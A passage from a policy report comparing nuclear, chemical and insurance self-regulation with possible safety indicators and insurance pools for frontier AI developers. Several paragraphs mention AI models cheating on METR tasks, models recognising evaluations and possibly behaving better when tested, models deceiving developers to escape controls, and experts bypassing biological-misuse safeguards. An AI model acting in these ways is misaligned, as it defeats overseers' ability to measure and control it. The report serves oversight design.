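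An indicator also becomes less informative when nearly every plant does well on it. Once the median plant has no automatic scrams, the scram rate cannot distinguish among plants in the better half of the industry. The NRC set its thresholds in 2000 so that about 95 percent of plants would be in the top category, green, and by the end of 2019 every plant was green on every indicator. Davis-Besse had also been green while acid was eating through its reactor lid, which none of the indicators was designed to detect. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* described a long debate over whether any indicator could capture safety culture, and treated the accident rate as only a clue. WANO has since added indicators in seven areas, including maintenance and organizational effectiveness, to catch declines earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring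 initiative*.

Nuclear operators have a theory that connects their safety measures to the accident they fear. Engineers model how a scram, followed by particular equipment failures, could melt a core. Using the NRC's models and data, the Nuclear Energy Institute estimated that the calculated risk of core damage fell by an average factor of 4.3 across six reactor types between the early 1990s and about 2020. The institute is a trade association with an interest in that result, and part of the drop follows automatically from fewer scrams, because scram frequency is an input to the model. But the model at least gives operators a reason why fewer scrams should mean less danger.

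### Measures of what a model can do

AI developers already have many measurements, but most are of a model's capability, which is more like a reactor's size than its scram rate. Capability measurements help to decide how much care a model requires, but they don't show whether the developer takes that care.

One of the best-known measures is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own. METR times skilled people doing a set of tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to find the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

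In June 2026 METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed without doing the task properly. Counting those attempts as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

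INPO and the NRC faced a smaller version of this problem in 1984 and solved it by deciding what to count. A rule on how to treat cheating would settle which time horizon to publish, but not which one matters for safety, because that depends on the purpose. The low figure better measures how much work a model can do without cheating, while the high one may better indicate what it can get past an automatic check. The rate of cheating may be more useful to a safety body than either figure, since it measures how often the model takes a shortcut when nobody has blocked it.

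Capability tests also become outdated quickly. When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, in October 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of them. By May 2025, leading models were solving more than 70 percent of a checked subset. By comparison, the median scram rate took almost two decades to reach zero. An AI body would have to replace its tests every year or two, and each replacement would break the trend that members use to see who is improving.

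Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to separate records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its safety. INPO's teams had the same problem at Peach Bottom, where operators slept on shift but not in front of the teams. Scram counts avoid this problem because they cover every day of the year. The nearest equivalent in AI is a record of what models do in ordinary use, which the developers hold.

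Developers also disagree on what level of capability should cause alarm. In the safety policies they had in 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each defined a level of cyberattack ability that would call for stronger protections. Anthropic's policy defined no such level and committed the company only to investigate. Each company also judged for itself whether its model had crossed a line. Two firms can therefore both report that they stayed within their limits and mean different things. The companies' accord with President Trump promises minimum standards, which may narrow these differences.

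### Measures of how a developer operates

Incident counts seem to be the natural AI counterpart to scrams. A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The state is to publish only anonymous, combined summaries, so nobody will be able to use them to rank the firms.

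Even with names attached, the counts would be hard to compare. A developer whose models do ten times as much work will have more incidents, so the count needs a denominator, perhaps a million hours of work by AI agents (models that take actions on their own). Detecting incidents is a harder problem. Everyone notices a scram because it takes a large power station off the grid, but an AI agent that exceeds its permissions may leave a trace only in logs that nobody reads. A developer that searches its logs carefully will therefore report more incidents than one that doesn't, so Pate's point about conscientious reporters applies more strongly to AI developers than it did to nuclear plants.

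Common test methods would remove some of the arbitrary differences between companies' results. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that lets different laboratories run the same test in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, has issued technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The reports give the companies a shared vocabulary. That puts them at about the stage the nuclear industry had reached in 1983, when utilities had a common guide but each chose its own numbers.

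Government institutes come closest to an independent measurement. Because one institute can test several companies' models, its results are more comparable than the companies' own. Most of these tests measure capability, but some measure protections the developer is responsible for. In December 2025 the UK institute reported how long its experts took to find a general way around models' safeguards against biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Hours of expert effort are a promising indicator because anyone can understand them and a firm can raise the number by building better defenses. But the result depends on who the experts are, and a firm that knows the method may defend against that method alone.

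The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies as a whole. No company scored above C+ in the summer 2025 edition. These grades resemble INPO's, but the panel doesn't visit the companies. It has to rely largely on what they publish or choose to disclose, so a secretive company with good practices can look the same as a careless one.

AI firms might find it easier to start with measures like some of the NRC's lesser-known indicators. The agency tracks the share of a plant's key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill in the previous two years, and increases its oversight if that share falls below 80 percent. In 2013 it also tracked how reliably the warning sirens worked, but it has since dropped that indicator. A developer could report similar numbers now, because measuring them doesn't require an accident or a theory of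 how one would happen.

| Nuclear measure | Possible AI counterpart | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Unauthorized actions per million hours of agent work | No common definition, and firms that look harder find more |
| Availability of safety systems | Share of internal agent activity for which monitoring was working | Only the developer sees the logs |
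| Emergency staff who took part in a drill | Staff on call who have practiced shutting down a model and cutting off its access | Little beyond agreement among the firms |
| Repair backlog, which INPO tried and rejected for comparing plants | Known safety problems still open when a model is released | Staff may stop recording problems |

Developers do not publish any of the AI measures in a common form. The drill measure would be the easiest to adopt and probably the least informative, since a firm can hold drills and still be careless. Outsiders would learn the most from the count of unauthorized actions, but firms would also have the strongest reason to define that measure narrowly.

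A new AI body would have to test which of its measures reflect safety. INPO did this by comparing its trial indicators with what inspectors found at the plants. Overdue maintenance, overtime and the repair backlog matched the inspectors' findings poorly, and INPO concluded that they were unsuitable for comparing plants. It could make this check because it had been sending teams into every member's plants for years. An AI body that began with numbers alone would have no inspection findings to compare them with, so it might not be able to tell whether its best-scoring member was safe.

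## Nuclear mutual insurance tied to peer ratings

INPO cannot fine a plant, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, may charge a plant more if INPO gives it the lowest grade. NEIL pays for damage to its members' plants, for decontamination after an accident and, under separate policies, for losses from an accidental outage. According to the insurance rating agency AM Best, NEIL writes essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities. A plant's neighbors are compensated through a separate system, set up by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which can bill all the other companies for one company's accident.

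### How NEIL uses INPO's grades

*Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015) contains the text of a policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, which Clark sent to the NRC on behalf of the plant's operator. For a premium of $4,785,000, NEIL promised up to $1.5 billion for any one accident in the year from April 2014, with a deductible of $2.5 million.

Under the policy, if INPO put the plant in category 5, the operator had to tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium. Telling NEIL was a condition of the cover, so an operator that failed to do so risked having no insurance. The policy would also end automatically if INPO suspended or canceled the operator's membership and nobody told NEIL within five business days.

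This is much less than a premium that rises and falls with INPO's grades. The policy lists no discount for a grade of 1 and no figure for the category 5 surcharge. NEIL sets its basic premiums from a separate rating manual, which may take account of better grades, but the policy itself includes only a penalty for the worst grade. Trout (2024) writes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must belong to INPO. Under the 2014 wording, an operator is penalized for hiding the loss of its INPO membership, but NEIL decides what to do about the loss itself. NEIL's board could cancel any policy on 60 days' notice.

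A surcharge on plants rated category 5 would also have worked poorly at Peach Bottom, because INPO had moved the plant out of that category four months before the NRC shut it down.

### One accident, 95 bills

Price-Anderson covers injuries, property damage and evacuation costs outside the plant in two layers. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for July 2025. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of about 20 insurance companies. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This payment is a retrospective premium, due only after an accident, which may be at another owner's plant. The 95 reactors include San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates.

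Under the formula in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, each reactor's share of the excess loss is its maximum premium divided by the total of all the maximums. If every reactor has the same maximum, each pays an equal share. If an accident does $5 billion of damage and the site's own insurance pays $500 million, the remaining $4.5 billion divided among 95 reactors is $47.4 million each. A company with 20 reactors would owe $947 million for an accident at another company's plant.

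The owners would pay the $47.4 million over two years, because the yearly limit is $24.7 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The service notes that this limit protects the owners but may delay payments to the public. If a court finds that the claims may exceed both layers, it can raise each reactor's maximum by 5 percent, or about $7.9 million. Congress then has to decide whether to provide more money, and the Act does not specify the source.

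| Damage to the public | Site's own insurance | Bill for each of 95 reactors | Yearly payments needed | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500 million | $5.3 million | 1 | None |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47.4 million | 2 | None |
| $15 billion | $500 million | $152.6 million | 7 | None |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | 7 | About $13.7 billion |

NEIL has a similar power over its members. Under the 2014 policy, it could demand up to ten times the annual premium, or $47.85 million from South Texas, if claims from any member used up NEIL's funds. AM Best reported in 2026 that NEIL had never done so and aims to keep enough money to pay for two maximum losses. NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so that they can pay if asked.

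Shared fate in the nuclear industry is therefore partly a financial liability that companies can quantify. Each additional $95 million of damage beyond the site's own insurance costs reactor owners $1 million per reactor. That gives chief executives a reason to care about the worst plant on INPO's list, apart from any worry about public opinion or new laws. But the sum is smaller than the phrase "hostages of each other" suggests, and so far owners have not had to pay it. After Three Mile Island, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million available.

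The same arithmetic weakens an owner's reason to be careful. The company that has the accident pays the same $47.4 million per reactor as every other company. Above the first $500 million, an owner with one reactor thus bears about 1 percent of the public's losses, whether the accident is its own or another company's. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. The owner would still lose the use of its plant, but NEIL covers part of that loss too. Someone other than the owner has to insist on care, and advocates of insurance as a form of regulation expect the insurers to do it.

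### Insurers as private regulators

NEIL employs engineers and publishes loss-control standards for its members, some of which a plant must meet to be insurable. When a plant fails to meet a standard, NEIL can raise its premium or deductible, or stop covering the property concerned. If NEIL learns of a dangerous condition, it can ask the operator to take the equipment out of service, and can suspend cover immediately if the operator refuses. An operator that disputes a decision can have the case heard by five employees of other member companies, whose opinion is not binding.

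Operators can also give up coverage and keep operating. The South Texas policy excluded fire damage to ten named structures, including a solvent building and an oil storage building, and to any combustible trailer or shed that did not meet NEIL's standards. This is reasonable for a shed, since the owner bears the loss. But it shows that operators can often refuse an insurer's demand by giving up coverage, an option they don't have with a regulator's order.

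The 2014 policy covers only sudden and unforeseeable events and excludes all rust and corrosion. Under that wording, NEIL would not have paid to replace the reactor lid that acid ate through at Davis-Besse, although it might have had to pay for a sudden accident that followed. The exclusion avoids moral hazard by making owners pay for their own neglected maintenance, but FirstEnergy still neglected maintenance at Davis-Besse.

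Premiums are too small to give plant owners much incentive. NEIL's primary policy for both South Texas reactors cost less than half of what it costs to recover from one simple scram, which INPO's Jeff Place puts at roughly $10 million. Liability insurance averages $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. Even if an insurer doubled either premium, the owner would still have a much stronger reason to avoid an outage. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for South Texas had a premium of $1.3 million and a maximum retrospective call of $6.6 million. By 2014 the premium had more than tripled and the maximum call had risen sevenfold, but nothing in the documents links either increase to how well the plant was run.

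Withdrawing coverage is a much stronger sanction than a surcharge. The NRC requires every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor, a rule it added after Three Mile Island. Only NEIL sells this insurance, so a plant that lost its NEIL policy would be in breach of federal rules. NEIL's leverage comes from this government rule, just as INPO's warnings had force because the NRC could close a plant. NEIL may also suspend coverage when the NRC orders a reactor to shut down, so a plant can face both sanctions at once.

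Some evidence suggests that insurers judge nuclear risk well. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and calculates an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with one of INPO's safety indexes. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while the leading government-commissioned estimate was one every 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

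That record is less impressive than it appears. Trout notes elsewhere that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, and a pool without competitors can charge extra because it has no rivals to undercut it. Either margin would raise the accident rate implied by the premiums, so the insurers could have been right by chance. The 1981 comparison also concerns the industry as a whole, but to make one careless operator more careful, an insurer has to tell it apart from the others and charge it accordingly. The correlation with INPO's index suggests that American Nuclear Insurers can tell operators apart, but the size of the premiums casts doubt on whether it charges them differently enough. Comparing members with non-members cannot show NEIL's effect, for the same reason that it cannot show INPO's.

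Critics of the Act also object to its liability cap, which they regard as a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear any damage above it. The NRC itself says that the cap helped to encourage private investment. *Nuclear Power* (2026), published by the free-market institute AIER, argues that market conditions should determine insurance and safety, without government incentives. Trout answers that a cap exists anyway, because no company can pay more than it owns, and lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes judgment-proof. If the law sets the cap above what the company is worth and makes it buy insurance up to the cap, victims are better off than under unlimited liability that the company could not pay.

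Trout's answer is persuasive about compensation but weaker about deterrence. Price-Anderson makes over $16 billion available, more than most single owners could pay, but most of that money comes from companies that did nothing wrong. The owner's remaining reasons to be careful are inspection, the value of its plant, and the NRC.

Nuclear insurance developed through government action as well as the market. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover, and insurers would not offer enough of it. Congress then required utilities to insure, made plant operators liable for damage regardless of who caused it, and promised public money for damage beyond the insured amount. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel 2023) treats nuclear insurance as a partnership among the government, insurers and power companies. A mutual set up by the AI industry alone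 would lack the government and the insurers.

### Proposals for an AI insurer

Trout (2024) proposes copying the nuclear scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer of a frontier model would be liable for the damage even if it had been careful, and victims could claim only against the developer, not against a business that used the model. The law would cap the liability and require developers to insure it.

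Trout argues that insurance should be compulsory because a developer that would go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to worry about how large the disaster is. He adds that the most successful developers are also likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because pessimists move more slowly. A premium makes them pay for the risk now, whatever their own opinion of it. Trout limits the scheme to losses that insurers could bear. His companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would make the government the insurer of last resort. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, had already written about using liability law against existential risks.

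In the 2025 paper, Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. He wrote it while working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though he states that the company did not fund the research. Under the design he considers worse, many AI companies would have to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Ordinary insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes, and wait to see what went wrong. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. This would meet the legal requirement, but a captive has no reason to question its owner.

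Under the better design, only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or the misuse of a model to make biological weapons. Cover from a captive, an insurer the developer owns, would not count. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured. He expects them to refuse to cover more than $500 million. The average single-reactor nuclear site pays about 0.2 percent a year for its $500 million of liability cover, so the quoted AI prices are roughly 30 to 45 times higher.

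Trout would use that refusal to push the developers into a mutual like NEIL. If they failed to agree on one, the government would force insurers into a pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which would cost the developers more. He thinks it is an advantage that either body would have no competitors. Safety research benefits every insurer in a market, so no single insurer wants to pay for it, but one that covers the whole industry keeps the benefit. He concedes that a monopoly insurer might oppose a stricter industry standard, because the standard would make its other policyholders easier to sue.

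According to Trout, insurers were already moving in 2025 to exclude AI risks explicitly from general policies and sell AI cover as an extra or a separate product. He judges that existing policies fall far short of the cover his preferred mandate would require, in both amount and scope.

Past losses help explain the insurers' caution. Before September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge. After the attacks, insurers withdrew, and the government had to offer a backstop to bring them back. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses this case to warn about silent exposure, meaning losses that a policy covers only because nobody thought to exclude them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many property insurers believed they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents,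 which works because Price-Anderson covers them. If insurers exclude AI and there is no equivalent of Price-Anderson for it, the loss falls on the victim or the company that used the model.

### What a pool needs and what AI has

| What a pool needs | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information about losses | Very few accidents, but decades of inspections, plant records and INPO grades | Little loss data and no common safety measures |
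| Similar members | 95 reactors, each with the same maximum bill | Perhaps a dozen developers of very different sizes |
| Bounded losses | Damage around one site, with a legal cap | Damage wherever customers use the model, and no special cap |
| Compulsory cover | The NRC requires it | Proposals only |

Of these, the shortage of loss data is the least decisive. Nuclear insurers never had many accidents to study either. They relied on engineering models and inspections, and Trout expects AI insurers to do the same because guessing would be too expensive on a large enough policy. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could compare the risks of different AI companies, given their record in cybersecurity, and he largely agrees. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of that year's premiums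 in claims. They had charged enough to cover the market as a whole, which does not require knowing which customers are careless. Trout thinks AI insurers could base premiums on crude signs of risk, such as the scale of a company's operations, and refuse to cover companies that skip particular precautions. AI companies would then pay more for growing fast, but careful ones would be rewarded only for the precautions on the insurers' list.

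The small number of developers matters more. It would make a pool much worse at spreading losses than one with 95 members, but better at creating peer pressure. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would add little caution. Divided equally among twelve developers, $200 billion comes to $16.7 billion each, about a hundred times the maximum charge per reactor under Price-Anderson. Several developers could not pay that, and NEIL's requirement of an investment-grade rating or collateral would exclude some or tie up their money. But each of the twelve would bear about 8 percent of the loss from any member's accident, including its own, compared with 1 percent among reactors, so members would have more reason to watch one another. A pool could be designed to create this pressure, with shared bills large enough to hurt but well below the full loss, and with the government covering the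 rest. Unequal developers would then have to agree whether to divide the bill equally, by revenue or by some measure of risk, an argument nuclear owners avoided by dividing it by number of reactors.

An AI pool would also have to decide what it insures. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity should have. A release of radiation has a place and a date, and instruments can detect it. But if a criminal uses three companies' models to attack a hospital, it may be impossible to establish which company's accident it was. The definition of "accident" in NEIL's policy would also exclude any harm that builds up gradually, as some of the damage people expect from AI would.

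Compulsory cover is the condition that a legislature could supply quickly. The insurer would still need something like INPO, because NEIL's category 5 clause depends on another organization's visits. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear utilities do with INPO. The mutual would then both grade and bill its owners, jobs that the nuclear industry gave to separate organizations. It might also find it harder than INPO does to get candid answers, because AI engineers would know that a candid answer could raise their employer's premium.

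## Chemicals and offshore oil: industry programmes without sanctions

INPO could complain to a plant owner's board, NEIL could raise the owner's premium, and the NRC could close the plant. The American chemical industry tried to restore its reputation with a program that had no comparable penalty. Only some chemical companies joined, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for INPO.

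### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox cite industry figures showing that favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls also found that people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little on its own for its reputation.

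In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 member companies made most of the industry's output. Canada's chemical producers had started the programme in 1985, and associations in other countries also adopted it. Many of these associations did not require members to take part, according to *Voluntary Codes*, so the American evidence comes from one of the stricter versions.

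Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the way customers used the products. They prescribed procedures but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

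Each year every member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the form. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors may agree to impose on each other.

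The association relied mainly on embarrassment. It held thousands of meetings a year where companies could discuss problems, hoping that the leaders would find the laggards there and press them to improve. INPO also uses embarrassment, but it ranks chief executives' plants based on inspections by other people, whereas the chemical executives compared reports that each company had written about itself.

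In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested the members' promise to be open with the public by telephoning 192 participating plants and asking nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced visits by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits and did not identify violations. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

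### Members against non-members

King and Lenox measured pollution with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of toxic emissions that factories have reported since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members made up roughly a tenth of the companies but owned a third of the plants.

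Large and well-known companies, which had reputations to protect, were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than similar companies. After the programme began in 1990, non-members sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped theirs up by less than 2 points. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were improving, but more slowly than non-members.

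King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership itself slowed companies' improvement. When they compared each company before and after it joined or left, the effect of membership on its standing within the industry was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had done either. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

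Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and if those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have lagged anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In an example from their working paper, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the program too, though nothing had changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner techniques from one plant to the other. If it does, the error in this example would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was.

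Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so a participating plant was nearly four years behind. The size of this effect is uncertain. Their earlier working paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, put it between a 2 percent reduction and a 12 percent increase. Neither version found the clear reduction that the program was supposed to produce.

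King and Lenox suggest how a safety program could make a company less careful. Before the program, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. A common code makes companies look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". It also lets a member defend itself after an accident by arguing that it was following accepted practice. Michael Givel, whose work Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, used the association's previously confidential documents to argue that the program was a publicity effort to head off regulation.

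Researchers could learn this only because a law required factories to report their emissions plant by plant, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. It would currently be almost impossible for frontier AI, where even California's new incident reports will reach the public only as anonymous summaries.

### Accidents and outside auditors

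The same program looks much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) compared members and non-members over the same years. It counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which companies had to report to the federal workplace safety agency. Participation reduced these by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. A second method paired each participating plant with a similar one outside the program and found a reduction of only 0.66. All the estimates showed a reduction, but their exact sizes deserve little weight, because the two methods differed so much and the first gave a larger reduction for one class of accidents (5.75 per 100 plants) than for all accidents together.

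A company has more reason to keep its promises on accidents than on pollution, because an explosion wrecks its own plant, injures its own staff and stops production, while the neighbors bear much of the harm from a steady release of toxic gas. Li and her colleagues similarly suggest that safety requirements may be in every plant's own interest. INPO had the same advantage in reducing scrams. An industry program seems to do best where it teaches firms to do things that are already in their own interest.

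Even the reduction in accidents may have been temporary. Li and colleagues found that from 1995 to 2010, members' plants no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other plants. Either the program had helped mainly in its first years, when Bhopal was recent, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

King and Lenox had concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can check on firms and impose penalties. The industry moved partly in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman responded to their findings by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. In June 2002 the association approved a requirement that members hire independent auditors. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to obtain it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. King later wrote,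 in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

The later evidence is less favourable. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after third-party auditing began, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Because accidents are rare, the second study could have missed a modest improvement, but that limitation does not apply to emissions.

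The independent auditors certified companies' management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting pollution targets without asking whether the targets are demanding. This suggests that outside audits alone may not be enough to make an AI safety program work.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

In a real industry, unlike an example of free riding with ten equal firms, some companies have much more to lose than others. Suppose one large company has 60 percent of an industry's sales and four small ones have 10 percent each. Each can spend $10 million a year on safety. Every company that does so saves the industry $30 million a year in lost sales and the cost of new regulation, and the five share this saving in proportion to their sales.

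The large company gets back $18 million from its own $10 million, so it spends the money whatever the others do. A small company gets back only $3 million. The table gives each company's yearly gain, in millions of dollars, compared with nobody spending anything.

| Who spends | Large company | Small company that spends | Small company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company only | 8 | n/a | 3 |
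| Large company and three small ones | 62 | 2 | 12 |
| All five | 80 | 5 | n/a |

Each small company prefers that everyone spend, because it then gains 5 instead of the 3 it gains when only the large company spends. But once everyone is spending, any small company can raise its gain from 5 to 12 by stopping. The other three have the same incentive, so the industry returns to the outcome in the first row.

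A fine of more than $7 million would stop this if the industry body always caught the shirker. If it catches one in four, the fine has to exceed $28 million, nearly three times what the company saved. With self-assessment, the chance of being caught is close to zero and no realistic fine would be large enough, so the industry body has to both inspect and punish.

A company expelled from the association still benefits from the industry's reputation, because the public doesn't know who belongs. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can also get many of the benefits of lobbying without joining. If a company saves $7 million a year by not complying, and expulsion only deprives it of advice and meetings worth $2 million a year, it still comes out $5 million ahead. If customers or insurers will deal only with members, and that is worth $9 million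 a year to the company, it will comply. Whoever decides how much membership is worth therefore has more power than the association over whether the company complies.

The large company could also pay small companies to spend. Each small company that spends is worth $18 million to the large one, so the large company could pay it the $7 million it would gain by shirking and still be $11 million better off. King and Lenox thought a company like Du Pont might join Responsible Care for such reasons, and might even share its own technology with weaker competitors. Frontier AI developers are also few and unequal in size, so the largest could have a similar reason to pay for others' safety work.

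Some economists hoped there would be enough firms of this kind to sustain a voluntary program by themselves. In Dawson and Segerson's model, a critical number of firms may keep cutting pollution while others free ride, because they would suffer most if the program collapsed and stricter rules followed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such firms in a working paper and found a significant reduction in pollution per employee attributable to Responsible Care at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

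### Threats from the state

Government can supply the penalty that an association lacks. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the state enforces rules that firms write for themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which he wrote with the legal scholar Ian Ayres, made this one step in a larger scheme. They proposed that an agency start with persuasion, because it is inexpensive and most firms will respond to it. If a firm doesn't, the agency warns it, then fines it, then prosecutes it, and finally suspends or cancels its license. When the firm starts to cooperate, the agency returns to milder measures.

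Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should be settled at the bottom. They applied the same idea to whole industries, with the government first leaving an industry to regulate itself, then turning to enforced self-regulation, and as a last resort writing detailed rules and punishing violations. Even if the agency seldom imposes the harshest penalties, they give firms a reason to settle early. King and Lenox begin their paper with the book's phrase about private regulation "by associations, by firms, by peers, and by individual consciousness". Responsible Care had this private regulation but no government enforcement behind it, whereas INPO had the NRC.

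The shadow of hierarchy is a looser version of the same idea. Its weakness is that the threat of legislation fades once an industry has headed off the law. Héritier and Eckert compared two European industries and found that one performed better than the other after that point, a difference they attribute to market incentives. Chemical plants also seem to have followed market incentives, keeping the promises that were profitable and neglecting the others.

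Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act to study when companies keep promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's willingness to do right but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

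The result on poor compliers is discouraging for programs like Responsible Care, which attracted the more polluting companies. The result on threats is harder to interpret. A company that promises under threat may want only to be left alone and do the minimum once the inspector has gone. Threats would then crowd out voluntary effort that might have lasted longer. But companies that volunteer without a threat may just be more conscientious, in which case the threat did no harm.

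The freight transport case suggests that even a credible threat can do damage. The industry was already developing its own standards when the European Commission's threat suddenly came, and Meyer describes the effect as counterproductive, although public authorities had a good deal of control over the process. One plausible explanation is that a company that expects a law soon has little reason to spend money on a private standard that the law may replace. Regular inspection doesn't create this problem, because it gives a company no reason to think its voluntary work will soon be obsolete. A government that wants an industry body to succeed may therefore do better to keep inspecting than to issue ultimatums, although it still needs the power to act if the body fails.

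### The Center for Offshore Safety

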